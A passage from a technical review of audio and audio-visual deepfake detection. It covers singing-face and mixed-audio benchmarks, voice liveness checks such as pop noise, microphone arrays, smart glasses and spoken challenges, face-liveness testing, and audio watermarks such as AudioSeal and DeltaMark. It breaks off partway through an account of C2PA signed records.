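|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuseTalk | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| LatentSync | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| KeySync | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Segna and colleagues suggest that detectors rely too much on synchronisation. This probably explains a good part of the drop, because SpeechForensics loses more than twice as many points as the picture-only detector in each row. It can't explain all of it, because the picture-only detector also does worse when the voice is real. Segna and colleagues also think cloned speech may lower the quality of the generated video, which would make those fakes easier to spot.

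Checking whether the sound matches the picture can fail outside talking-head videos, because many ordinary videos have music or a narrator that needn't match what is shown. *Less is More* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between sound and picture and treated low similarity as a sign of a fake. The AUC was 0.82 on FakeAVCeleb but 0.40 on MVAD, a dataset that also covers animals, objects and scenery. In MVAD, the fakes matched their sound better than the real videos did.

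Peng and colleagues therefore trained separate detectors for sound and picture and used the higher of the two fake probabilities. Their system narrowly won a 2026 contest on this kind of video, with an AUC of 0.96. On validation clips they drew at random from the training data, the audio detector had an AUC of 0.994 and the visual detector 0.997, so the picture offered almost no advantage, at least with familiar generators.

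### Singing faces

Synchronisation is hard to check in singing, because singers stretch vowels and instruments cover parts of the voice. Liu and colleagues built the Singing Head DeepFake dataset (SHDF) to study this problem. It has 2,600 real clips of 80 singers from YouTube and 3,000 fakes made with the face generators MEMO, Hallo2 and EchoMimic. The fakes use both real and AI-generated songs.

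They tested six existing detectors and their own, T-AVFD, none of which had trained on singing. These are the AUCs, with two datasets of talking faces for comparison:

| Detector | Uses | FakeAVCeleb | TalkingHeadBench | SHDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CViT | Picture | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| EfficientViT | Picture | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| RealForensics | Both | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| LipFD | Both | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
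| AVAD | Both | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| AVH-Align | Both | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| T-AVFD | Both | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

All six existing detectors score at or below chance on SHDF. Four of them also score below 0.5 on TalkingHeadBench, which has newer fakes than FakeAVCeleb but no singing, so these four may fail on fakes from modern generators whether or not they contain singing.

The evidence that singing makes detection worse is much stronger for AVH-Align. Liu and colleagues used MEMO to make 500 talking videos and 500 singing videos of the same people. AVH-Align's AUC was 0.88 on talking and 0.42 on singing, and a change of generator can't explain the drop because MEMO made both sets. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate real singers as less well synchronised than fake ones, possibly because the generators move the lips to fit the song, while a real singer in a music video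 may be miming.

Retraining AVH-Align on 1,500 real singing clips raised its AUC on SHDF from 0.37 to 0.64 but lowered it on AVLips, a talking dataset, from 0.85 to 0.53.

T-AVFD does better because it also uses the face itself. It compares the face with phrases such as "a real human face" and "a fake human face", using a model that links images to text. Without the facial features, it had only the comparison of lips and sound, and its AUC dropped slightly on speech (from 0.93 to 0.91 on TalkingHeadBench) but to no better than guessing on singing (from 0.80 to 0.45 on SHDF).

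SHDF tests only whether the face is fake, so it can't show whether audio detectors would do better. Audio detectors trained on speech have also done poorly on songs, and most were near chance in *SingFake*. Singing therefore makes detection harder in both media, and it also removes the cue that only video has.

### What a voice clip offers

An audio-only detector can still use traces of the vocoder, the rhythm and pitch of the speech, breathing, and background sound. Lisena and colleagues argue that rhythm and breathing patterns are hard to forge consistently, but they provide no measurements.

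It is harder to show someone what is wrong with a fake voice than with a fake video. A viewer can pause a video to examine a warped ear or a blurred tooth, but a listener can't pause a recording to examine a sound. An analyst can display the sound as a spectrogram, but most people can't read one, and compression can leave marks that look like signs of synthesis. A frame-level detector can mark where a suspicious passage starts and ends without identifying what is wrong with it. This difference between audio and video seems real, and it matters in courtrooms and newsrooms, but nobody appears to have measured how often analysts can name a specific error in either medium.

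Visible errors also help ordinary viewers less than one might expect. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were 63.3% accurate on FakeAVCeleb clips, compared with 87.5% to 97.5% for detectors. Viewers also sometimes recognize a fake by its voice. In Segna and colleagues' study, they rated 27% of LatentSync fakes with a cloned voice as real or probably real, compared with 67% of those with a real voice. For KeySync, the figures were 38% and 63%. Each comparison includes only 30 clips with a real voice, so the differences are rough estimates.

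Audio also has the practical advantage of being compact. Four seconds of speech at 16 kHz is 64,000 numbers, while the same length of small colour video (224 by 224 pixels, 25 frames a second) is about 15 million. An audio detector can process every sample, whereas Peng and colleagues' visual detector uses 16 frames per video. No experiment here isolates the effect of compactness on accuracy, so this too is an argument without direct evidence.

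#### The same model with sound, picture or both

*BabelFake* has the most direct evidence for an audio disadvantage. Segna and colleagues took BRAVEn, a model pretrained for recognising speech from sound and lip movements, and trained a single-layer classifier on its features. Their overall audio scores include fakes with real voices, in which an audio detector has nothing to find. Averaging only the five sets of fakes with cloned voices gives these AUCs:

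| Training dataset | Sound only | Picture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeak | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| MAVOS-DD | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Sound did worse than the picture in both cases. But BRAVEn was built to recognise words, so it may discard the faint traces a vocoder leaves, and a single layer can't recover them. The gap may therefore be due more to BRAVEn than to a lack of evidence in the sound.

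#### MADBench: fake sound over real video

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *MADBench* how much the audio model matters. They started with 1,378 YouTube clips and separated each soundtrack into speech and background. Each clip appears in four versions: all real, fake speech, fake background, and both fake. The video is always real.

Three existing audio-visual detectors, including AVH-Align, were close to chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.53. They were designed for faces and speech, so it is unsurprising that they missed fake backgrounds. Voice conversion keeps the original timing, so converted speech might still match the lips. But text-to-speech should often fail to match them, and AVH-Align's AUC on fake speech was only 0.55. Li and colleagues suggest that these detectors don't work well on varied scenes.

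General-purpose models did far better when the researchers trained a small classifier on their features. These are some of the AUCs from sound alone:

| Model | Fake speech | Fake background |
|---|---|---|
| DF Arena 1B | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| PE-AV | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| CLAP | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| CAV-MAE Sync | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| WavLM | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AASIST | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fake backgrounds are easier to detect than fake speech. This holds for the general audio-visual models, but not for DF Arena 1B, a deepfake detector trained on speech, singing and environmental sound. A fake background also made fake speech harder to detect for two of the three audio-visual models, lowering their AUC on fake speech by about 0.14, while fake speech hardly affected the detection of fake backgrounds.

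Adding the video made all three audio-visual models worse. ImageBind's AUC for finding any fake fell from 0.96 to 0.91. All four versions of a clip have the same video, so the picture alone can't show which is fake. In principle, a model could detect a mismatch between sound and scene, but there was little sign of this. In a separate test of whether the background matched the scene, CAV-MAE Sync had an AUC of 0.81 with the right video and 0.80 with the wrong one.

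The high scores may be partly due to how Li and colleagues built the clips. They subtract the estimated speech from the original soundtrack and treat the remainder as the background, so adding the two back together restores the soundtrack exactly. Any errors in the separation cancel out in the real version but remain when only one part is replaced. A detector could therefore learn to recognise separation errors instead of synthesis.

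#### General-purpose AI models

Chatbots and similar models that accept both sound and video seem to be weaker on audio. *AVFakeBench* (2025) found that most of them did noticeably better on video forgeries and almost completely failed on audio ones. In *MOZAIC* (2026), none of five models reliably detected fake audio when video was present. Removing the sound changed their accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and three of them did better without it. Even on video, the best of the five, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of only 64%, where guessing would score 50%.

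### Was audio neglected?

Khanjani, Watson and Janeja made an early version of the complaint in *How Deep Are the Fakes?* (2021), writing that most surveys overlooked audio deepfakes. They reviewed over 140 methods and found that most concerned video. But their count includes methods for making deepfakes, and they report that video generation got particular attention, so the count doesn't show how much work went into detection.

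*Passive Deepfake Detection* (Nguyen-Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports over 20 visual datasets, 11 audio datasets and three that combine sound and video. Its table lists only 17 different visual datasets, because three appear under both images and video. Fourteen of the 17 include video. The audio list starts with ASVspoof 2019, and adding the 2015 and 2017 editions would bring it to 13.

The dates don't suggest neglect either:

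| Year | Speech | Face video |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | ASVspoof 2015 | – |
| 2017 | ASVspoof 2017 | – |
| 2018 | – | UADFV, DF-TIMIT |
| 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | FaceForensics++, DFDC |
| 2020 | – | Celeb-DF, DeeperForensics |
| 2021 | ASVspoof 2021, WaveFake | ForgeryNet, KoDF |
| 2024 | ASVspoof 5, MLAAD | DF40 |

UADFV, one of the first face-video datasets, had only 49 fakes. Research on both video and audio detection then relied on a few datasets for too long. According to Nguyen-Le and colleagues, more than 90% of papers trained detectors on FaceForensics++ for images and video, or on WaveFake or ASVspoof 2019 for audio.

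Surveys have paid less attention to audio than to images and video. Of the ten earlier surveys that Nguyen-Le and colleagues compare, seven cover only images or video, one covers only audio, and two cover several media. Nguyen-Le and colleagues also credit a 2023 survey as the first to review fake-audio detection, although Khanjani and colleagues' paper came out two years earlier. Audio work may have been overlooked partly because speech researchers wrote about "spoofing" and "countermeasures" for years before "deepfake" became common, so someone searching for deepfake research could easily miss their papers.

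Audio was also neglected in datasets that combine sound and video. FakeAVCeleb uses three methods to alter faces but only one to clone voices. *Toward Generalized Detection of Synthetic Media* (2025) lists accuracy on that dataset as nearly 100% for audio and 61% to 90% for video. This early result in audio's favour is hard to trust because the audio detectors had only one voice cloner to learn and could use a telltale silence to identify fakes.

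The complaint is most justified for singing. FSD and SingFake, two of the first datasets of fake songs, appeared in 2023, eight years after the first ASVspoof contest. Liu and colleagues describe SHDF, from 2026, as the first audio-visual deepfake dataset designed for singing.

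## Can a liveness check show that a live person is speaking?

Deepfake detectors look for signs of synthesis, so they can't stop a thief who plays a genuine recording of a customer to a voice login system. Stopping this attack requires a liveness check, which tests whether someone is speaking into the microphone at that moment. Voice login also needs speaker verification, which compares the voice with earlier recordings of the customer.

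### Why voice login needs three checks

An attack can pass two of these checks and fail the third:

| What the system hears | Sounds like the customer? | Synthetic? | Someone speaking live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thief's own voice | No | No | Yes |
| A recording of the customer, through a loudspeaker | Yes | No | No |
| A thief speaking through a voice converter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
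| Cloned speech, through a loudspeaker | Yes | Yes | No |

Only speaker verification can catch a thief who speaks in their own voice, and only a liveness check can catch a replayed recording of the customer. Catching live voice conversion requires a deepfake detector, because a person really is speaking and the converted voice sounds like the customer.

Speaker verification alone offers little protection against cloning. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026; not the *TwinShift* team) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three openly available systems. They set their speaker verification model to accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors, yet cloned speech from all three systems often passed. They had trained this model themselves using a standard design, although their abstract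 describes the verification systems as commercial. The result therefore suggests a weakness in the technology but is not direct evidence about any bank's product.

Adding a deepfake detector helped when the detector had been trained on speech from the same cloning system. XLS-R with AASIST had an EER of 0.83% on speech from the three systems in its training data but 24.84% on speech from eight others. The test on those eight had only 326 clips, so its result could easily be off by several points, though it fits the other evidence on unfamiliar generators.

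Using all three checks also inconveniences more customers. If the checks wrongly reject genuine customers at rates $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and their errors are independent, the share that fails at least one is

$$1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3).$$

At 3% each, the total is 8.7%, or about one customer in eleven. An operator can reduce this by loosening the thresholds, but each check then lets through more of the attacks that only it can catch.

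### Traces of a loudspeaker

A loudspeaker slightly distorts the sound it plays. *Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) describes a check for voice assistants that looks for this distortion in the spectrum. The check adds up the power at each frequency over the whole command, then gives a small classifier 97 measurements of how that power is spread across frequencies.

In one example, about 70% of a live voice's power lay below 1 kHz. When a phone replayed the voice, the power was spread more evenly, with 70% of it below about 4 kHz. Good standalone loudspeakers preserve the overall distribution of power better but produce fewer sharp peaks at low frequencies, so the classifier measures those peaks too.

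Void had an EER of 0.3% on recordings from 120 participants, 15 playback devices and 12 recording devices. Its EER was 11.6% on the replay recordings from the 2017 ASVspoof contest, which came from 42 speakers and a wider range of equipment. The best contest entry, a much larger system, reached 6.7%. Void caught 90.2% of synthetic speech and 86.3% of replays that the researchers had equalised to hide the distortion.

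Rooms also change the spectrum, which is another problem. In *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2022) rebuilt Void and found it 98.8% accurate on their own indoor recordings, but 84.4% accurate on ReMasc, a dataset that includes recordings made outdoors and in vehicles.

ASVspoof's physical-access task tests the same ability on simulated replays. A detector that does well on it may be useless on the logical-access task, where the attacks never pass through a loudspeaker. Simulation lets the organisers control the room and the distance to the microphone, but it may leave out quirks of real equipment. The contest also gives detectors a finished recording, so it can't test methods that need extra sensors or some action by the speaker.

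### Breath at the microphone

When someone speaks close to a microphone, bursts of breath hit it and cause a low thump called pop noise, which loudspeakers reproduce poorly. In *Voice liveness detection algorithms based on pop noise caused by human breath*, Shiota, Villavicencio and colleagues (2015) looked for sudden rises in energy below 40 Hz, which is lower than the pitch of a voice. The bursts typically last 20 to 100 milliseconds.

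They recorded 17 Japanese women with three kinds of microphone, then cloned the women's voices and played the clones through a loudspeaker. They also measured how much the liveness check helped a speaker verification system:

| Microphone | EER of the liveness check | Verification EER, no attacks | With attacks | With attacks and the liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 3.95% | 4.28% | 6.61% | 4.45% |
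| Voice recorder | 4.73% | 5.49% | 5.53% | 5.48% |
| Camcorder | 36.06% | 4.69% | 6.61% | 5.23% |

With the headset, the liveness check reversed nearly all of the attacks' effect on speaker verification. Little can be learned about the check from the voice recorder results, because the attacks hardly affected verification there. With the camcorder microphone, the check performed poorly by itself, but adding it to speaker verification still helped somewhat.

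Shiota and colleagues also tried adding a second microphone with a pop filter and subtracting its signal from the unfiltered one to isolate the breath noise. This method should capture pop noise at all frequencies, but the EER rose for all three types of microphone, to 29.11% for the voice recorder.

Shiota and colleagues built the cloned voices from recordings made with a pop filter, so the generator had no breath bursts to imitate. These fakes may have been easier to catch than fakes made from speech with pop noise, which the researchers acknowledge they still needed to test. In later work by Gupta, Chodingala and Patil, a simple pop-noise detector used as a baseline was only 62.08% accurate. Their own version, which analysed the low frequencies differently, did much better.

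### Magnets, sound fields and body vibration

Most loudspeakers contain a magnet and a coil, so a phone's compass sensor can sometimes detect one nearby. *MagLive* (2024) combines that sensor with the phone's microphone to distinguish a person from a loudspeaker. Distance limits this approach. The review *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes an earlier magnetic method as reliable only within 6 to 8 centimetres of the phone.

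Several microphones can provide evidence from farther away. Smart speakers often have six or more in a ring, and sound from a mouth reaches them in a slightly different pattern from sound from a loudspeaker. Meng and colleagues' system, ArrayID, measures how much the sound level varies around the ring. If $y_k(f)$ is the level of frequency *f* at microphone *k*, the basic measurement is

$$A(f) = \operatorname{std}_k\!\left[\log y_k(f)\right].$$

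Meng and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which sound spreads from a single point and the air absorbs some of it. The model shows why the measurement changes little when the speaker moves. It can't explain why people and loudspeakers differ, because the source's spectrum adds the same amount to every logarithm and so drops out of the standard deviation. They probably differ because mouths and loudspeakers aren't single points and send sound in different directions, as the researchers note when discussing a more advanced attack.

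ArrayID, which also uses other features, had an EER of 0.17% on 32,780 recordings from 20 users and 14 playback devices. At its ordinary threshold, the system accepted 13 of 22,539 replays and rejected 40 of 10,241 live commands. It was still 98.2% accurate when people walked around as they spoke.

Accuracy was lower for new users, averaging 92.97% when Meng and colleagues left each user out of the training data in turn, and falling to 74.53% for one person. Background noise of 65 decibels reduced accuracy to 86.3%. A short enrolment helps a lot, with about 51 commands per user, recorded in less than three minutes, being enough for an EER of 0.96%.

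#### Smart glasses

Glasses can hold microphones around the speaker's head and sensors that pick up vibration through skin and bone. For *AuthGlass* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 42 people spoke while wearing a frame with 14 ordinary microphones and two bone-conduction sensors in the nose pads. The researchers then replayed the speech through a loudspeaker at six positions, and through the mouth of a dummy head and torso wearing the glasses.

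Their liveness check uses only the ordinary microphones:

1. Measure when the voice reaches each microphone, and how loud it is there, compared with the microphone at the centre of the frame.
2. Average these differences over the command to get one pattern for timing and one for loudness.
3. Compare both patterns with the averages for genuine wearers.
4. Accept the command if both are similar enough.

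If the command passes both liveness thresholds, a separate network compares the voice with the enrolled wearer's. Xu and colleagues set each threshold to accept 97% of genuine speech, so the two together could accept as little as 94%.

With all the microphones, the check was highly accurate against the loudspeaker but only 76% accurate against the dummy. Using only the seven most useful microphones raised that to just over 96%. The researchers picked those seven by trying combinations on the attacks in their own benchmark, so that figure may be too high. When they used microphone positions and sampling rates like those of two commercial models, Ray-Ban Meta and Rokid, accuracy against the dummy was about 50%, no better than guessing. The Rokid layout also failed against a loudspeaker 25 centimetres in front of the wearer.

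Earlier methods often did very well on the attack they were trained on and worse on others. Xu and colleagues suggest that some had learned to recognise a particular loudspeaker. Deepfake detectors have the same weakness with unfamiliar generators.

Checks based on body vibration have given mixed results. Ahmed and colleagues report that an earlier system using wearables such as glasses or earbuds detected about 97% of attacks. But Xu and colleagues tested a method that checked whether airborne sound matched bone vibration, and it couldn't separate live speech from attacks. Sound from a loudspeaker can shake the bone sensor too, and the dummy's mouth produced a similar match.

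### Asking the caller to do something difficult

A call centre can ask a caller to whisper or speak with a hand over their mouth. A voice converter trained on ordinary speech may handle this badly. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) proposed such a system for phone calls. The system also checks that the caller performed the task and that the voice stayed the same, since an impostor could otherwise ignore the request or briefly switch off the converter.

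Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, compared 20 tasks. One hundred people made 18,600 recordings, and the researchers used a voice converter called FreeVC to turn them into 1.6 million fakes. They then scored each clip on whether it fitted the task, how natural it sounded and how many words a speech recogniser could recover. These are the AUCs for telling fakes from genuine recordings with that score:

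| Task | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary speech) | 0.56 |
| Talk over instrumental music | 0.98 |
| Cup a hand over the mouth | 0.97 |
| Say foreign words | 0.97 |
| Whisper | 0.92 |
| Sing | 0.70 |
| Read slowly | 0.55 |
| Clap while speaking | 0.51 |

The best ten tasks averaged 0.887, a large improvement over the 0.56 for ordinary speech. But the 0.56 came from a measure of sound quality rather than a trained deepfake detector, which might do much better without any task. Mittal and colleagues also chose the best ten using the same data, which makes their average slightly too high.

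People could also use the tasks to detect fake speech. On a smaller and harder set of clips, listeners were 72.6% accurate alone and 79.4% accurate with advice from the machine. Accuracy rose to 84.5% when the machine's answer was used whenever a listener was unsure. The machine alone was 87.7% accurate, so involving people didn't make the system more accurate, although Mittal and colleagues argue that people and machines complement each other. The reason to involve people is that someone should be responsible for rejecting a customer.

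Genuine callers don't always perform the task recognisably. Human reviewers judged that participants had done so in 86% of recordings on average, but in only 43% when the task was to hold their nose. Tasks can also stop working as voice converters improve. Six of the nine tasks from the earlier *Deepfake CAPTCHA* work were ineffective against FreeVC, although they had worked against an older converter. A call centre would need to retest its tasks regularly, and over real phone lines, because Mittal and colleagues converted saved recordings instead of running live calls.

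### What a phone call removes

Most of the physical evidence never reaches the other end of a phone call. A channel that starts at about 300 Hz removes the energy below 40 Hz that Shiota and colleagues used to find pop noise. They couldn't test their method on a standard collection of telephone speech because it contained no pop noise. The call also combines everything into one audio channel, so the receiver can't compare microphones, and it carries no compass or vibration sensor readings.

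Some traces of a loudspeaker may survive a phone call, but the network adds its own distortion. An impostor may not need a loudspeaker, because they can speak into a microphone while software converts their voice live and sends the result straight into the call. Mittal and colleagues argue that liveness checks are ineffective in principle against such an impostor, who is a real person and can respond naturally to questions. A sensor beside the impostor's mouth would confirm that someone was speaking, but not that the voice on the line was theirs.

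This is an injection attack, in which audio enters the software without coming from the microphone it is meant to use. The attacker might use a program that pretends to be a microphone, or tamper with the app itself. A loudspeaker detector can't catch this attack, because no loudspeaker is used. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker can't tamper with the data inside the glasses. Their accuracy figures don't apply if that assumption is wrong.

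Defending against injection means checking the device as well as the sound. The maker of a smart speaker can design it to accept audio only from its built-in microphones. A microphone that signs its recordings could extend that protection to other software. But a bank has no control over the device a customer uses to make an ordinary phone call.

### How do face checks compare?

Remote face checks start with some advantages over voice checks. They usually run in an app that can use the phone's camera directly, and some phones also have depth sensors. Users also see nothing unusual in looking at a camera, but may find it strange to whisper to a bank. An "active" face check asks the user to do something, such as turn their head, while a "passive" one only analyses the images.

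NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover logins to US federal services, prohibit voice comparison. They allow face recognition only with a check for presentation attacks, such as a photograph or mask held up to the camera. NIST recommends testing this check under the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 and showing that the system accepts fewer than 7% of impostor attacks.

A 7% acceptance rate is not very strict if the attacker can keep trying. NIST allows up to ten consecutive failures before a system with a suitable check has to impose a delay. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, an attacker would have about a 52% chance of getting through within ten attempts:

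$$1-0.93^{10} \approx 0.52.$$

Repeated attempts with the same mask probably aren't independent, so the real chance could be lower. NIST also requires a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone, alongside any biometric check, so fooling the camera isn't enough to log in.

Face checks also have public, independent tests. The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems in a programme called RIVTD. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median error on printed photos and screen images was 2%, but one system had an error of 88%. Results also varied with the type of phone.

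Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that a follow-up programme, RIVR, again found in 2026 that performance varied widely. Liveness detection worked better than checking identity documents but far worse than matching faces. Some vendors still had trouble with wrongly rejecting real users. Paravision rejected fewer than 0.5% of them, while Identy.io rejected 6%, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. These named results may be better than average, because vendors with poor scores have little reason to identify themselves.

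Face liveness is therefore far from solved, and a test with masks and screens doesn't show how well a system resists injected video. But a buyer can compare face systems on the same attacks, whereas most voice studies used their own speakers, equipment and attacks. This makes it hard to tell whether ArrayID's 0.17% is better than Void's 0.3%. ASVspoof's replay tasks provide a common test for methods that need only a recording, but not for methods that use microphone arrays, wearables or challenges.

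### Where does voice liveness work?

The best evidence is for smart speakers and similar devices whose makers control the microphones. There, the main threat is often a command played by a television or another loudspeaker, and after a false alarm the user may only have to repeat a request. Speech recognition engineers told Ahmed and colleagues that a usable check for voice assistants needed an EER of about 10% or less and a delay of less than 100 milliseconds. Void was designed to meet both limits. On a desktop computer, ArrayID took 120 milliseconds with six microphones and 380 with eight, though faster hardware would reduce these times.

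Sensors in a headset or a phone held close to the mouth can also provide useful evidence if the app can trust them. For a payment or account change, even a good voice liveness check should be only one part of the login. The checks are weakest on an ordinary incoming call. Giving the caller an unexpected task may expose a voice converter, but calling the customer back on a known number avoids relying on the sound at all.

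Liveness checks can't test a recording that is already circulating. If a voice message attributed to a politician appears online, it is too late to measure the breath at the microphone or ask the speaker to whisper. Playing the file to a liveness detector doesn't help either, because an authentic recording and a fake both come out of a loudspeaker.

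## Can watermarks and signed recordings show where audio came from?

A recording that is already online can carry information about its origin if the software or device that made it added some at the time. A speech generator can hide a watermark in everything it produces, and a recorder can attach a signed statement of how it captured the sound. Checking for these can work even when synthetic audio has no detectable flaws, but only if the makers of generators and recorders add the watermark or statement and it survives until someone checks.

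*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduces a watermark, AudioSeal, and compares it with an ordinary detector for the speech generator Voicebox. Both distinguished Voicebox's speech from untouched recordings without error. When the genuine speech had also been through a vocoder, the ordinary detector's accuracy was only 70% to 91%, while AudioSeal still made no errors. AudioSeal had an easier task because every fake already carried its watermark.

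### How AudioSeal marks speech

AudioSeal consists of two neural networks, an embedder and a detector, which San Roman and colleagues trained together on one-second clips:

1. The embedder takes a waveform *s* and produces a quiet signal δ of the same length. The marked audio is $s_w = s + \delta$.
2. The training software picks short stretches of the marked audio and replaces some with the original, some with silence and some with another recording. This teaches the detector to find where a mark starts and stops.
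3. The software then edits the clip, for example by adding noise or echo, filtering it or changing its speed.
4. The detector estimates, for each of the 16,000 samples in a second, the probability that the sample carries the mark.

Training has to balance two aims that conflict, because a louder mark is easier to find but also easier to hear. The detection part of the loss is the average cross-entropy over all *T* samples,

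$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}\big(D(s')_t,\, y_t\big),$$

where $D(s')_t$ is the detector's output for sample *t* of the edited clip and $y_t$ is 1 if that sample is marked. Several other terms penalise audible changes. The most distinctive one relies on masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide a quieter one at the same moment and pitch. It divides the audio into windows by time *w* and frequency band *b*, and compares the loudness of the mark with that of the speech:

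$$l_b^w = \text{Loudness}(\delta_b^w) - \text{Loudness}(s_b^w), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{loud}} = \sum_{b,w} \text{softmax}(l)_b^w \; l_b^w.$$

The softmax gives most of the weight to the windows where the mark is loudest relative to the speech. If the mark is 30 decibels below the speech in one window and 10 below it in another, training focuses almost entirely on quieting the mark in the second window, because making an inaudible part quieter has no benefit.

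To check a clip, the detector averages its output over all the samples and reports a mark if the average exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. It can also locate a marked passage inside a longer recording. When one second of a ten-second clip carried the mark, the overlap between the true and detected passages was 99% of their combined length.

The mark can also hold a 16-bit message that identifies which version of a generator made the clip. San Roman and colleagues describe this identification as almost perfect with 1,000 versions, even after editing. That looks optimistic, since with 10,000 versions AudioSeal identified the right one for only 56.4% of clips, averaged over the edits they tried.

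### What does the watermark survive?

In San Roman and colleagues' own tests, AudioSeal detected essentially every marked clip after MP3 or AAC compression, and 98% after compression with the neural codec EnCodec. When white noise was added instead, it detected 86% and wrongly flagged 4% of unmarked clips. When a filter removed low frequencies, it did little better than guessing. The team used the correct labels to choose the best threshold for each edit, which an operator can't do.

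Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, instead kept each detector's threshold fixed. They tested AudioSeal, an older watermark called WavMark, and their own DeltaMark on 2,000 three-second clips of speech. These are the shares of marked clips that each one detected:

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | DeltaMark |
|---|---|---|---|
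| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| AAC, 64 kbps | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Echo | 99.8% | 92.0% | 100% |
| White noise, 20 dB below the speech | 52.0% | 6.6% | 99.7% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps, once | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps, four times | 11.2% | 0% | 89.3% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps, once | 60.5% | 0% | 92.5% |
| DAC, seven quantizers | 55.2% | 0% | 96.5% |
| TiCodec | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |

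Ordinary compression hardly affects a watermark, but neural codecs can erase it completely. *NeuMark* (2026) found the same pattern with other codecs. Listeners can't hear a watermark, and a neural codec saves space by discarding what they can't hear and then generating a new waveform. Many speech generators contain a neural codec, so running a marked clip through another voice tool may remove the mark even if nobody intended that.

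DeltaMark does better because it adds its signal to EnCodec's internal representation of the sound, in directions that the codec tends to preserve. But it lowers speech quality. It scored 3.32 on PESQ, an automatic quality measure with a maximum of about 4.5, while AudioSeal scored 4.48. Most of DeltaMark's loss comes from passing the speech through EnCodec rather than from the watermark. DeltaMark also raised false alarms on 15.1% of unmarked clips with white noise, which makes the 99.7% in the table less impressive.

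#### False alarms after processing

Processing audio can shift a watermark detector's scores, as it does a deepfake detector's, and cause false alarms. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) measured this on spoken answers from the voice model Moshi. After eight passes through the codec Mimi, AudioSeal detected 22.5% of the marked answers and also flagged 10.5% of the unmarked ones. After eight passes through EnCodec, it flagged 82.3% of the marked answers and 75.3% of the unmarked ones, so a positive result was very weak evidence of a watermark.

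Eight passes is extreme, but Brulec and colleagues saw a milder effect after a single pass. AudioSeal's false alarm rate rose from 0.5% at 24 kbps to 7.6% at 1.5 kbps. San Roman and colleagues note that on a platform handling a billion clips a day, even a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would send about a million of them to reviewers.

#### Where the tests disagree

Published robustness figures for the same watermark can differ widely. With white noise at the same nominal level, AudioSeal detected 52% of marked clips in tests by Brulec and colleagues but only 4% in *LambdaMark* (2026). *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) reports that AudioSeal recovered 99.9% of its message bits across six codecs, while *StreamMark* (2026) reports 57% accuracy, close to guessing, after compression with Opus, a codec common in online calls. When *CRAW* (2026)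 tested AudioSeal on clips with 95% of the audio removed, the F1 score was either 0.995 or 0.101, depending on which part was removed. Differences in bitrate, clip length and software version may explain these gaps. Most of these papers also introduce a rival watermark, so the researchers had little reason to find settings that suited AudioSeal.

An ordinary phone call may do relatively little damage to an AudioSeal watermark. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings*, AudioSeal puts most of its energy below about 2 kHz, a range that phone lines largely keep. That also explains why removing low frequencies weakens the watermark so much.

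Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarks for speech and music against 22 types of processing in 109 configurations, including ordinary edits, AI tools and replay through a loudspeaker. No watermark survived all of the tests, though their developers had not claimed that any of them could withstand re-recording.

Deliberate attacks threaten watermarks more than accidental damage does. San Roman and colleagues found that an attacker with a copy of the detector could defeat it while keeping the audio quality high, but attackers without one had to degrade the sound badly. They therefore advise developers to keep the detector's weights secret. Anyone can download the standard version of AudioSeal, so a company that wants this protection has to train its own version and let the public query it through a website or app.

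### How does a signed record work?

A watermark has room for very little information. A signed record can describe the file's history in detail, but it travels beside the audio instead of inside the sound. The main standard comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose specification (C2PA, 2026) reached version 2.3 in January. C2PA (2025) calls the record a Content Credential and includes audio recordings among the things it can describe. imgkey's *C2PA overview*, an unofficial explainer, sets out the structure, which for a voice recording would work roughly like this:

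1. The recorder, editor or generator writes statements about the file, such as which tool made it and what edits followed.
2. It computes a hash of the audio, a short string that changes if even one sample changes.
3. It combines the hash of the audio with hashes of the statements and signs the result using a private key.
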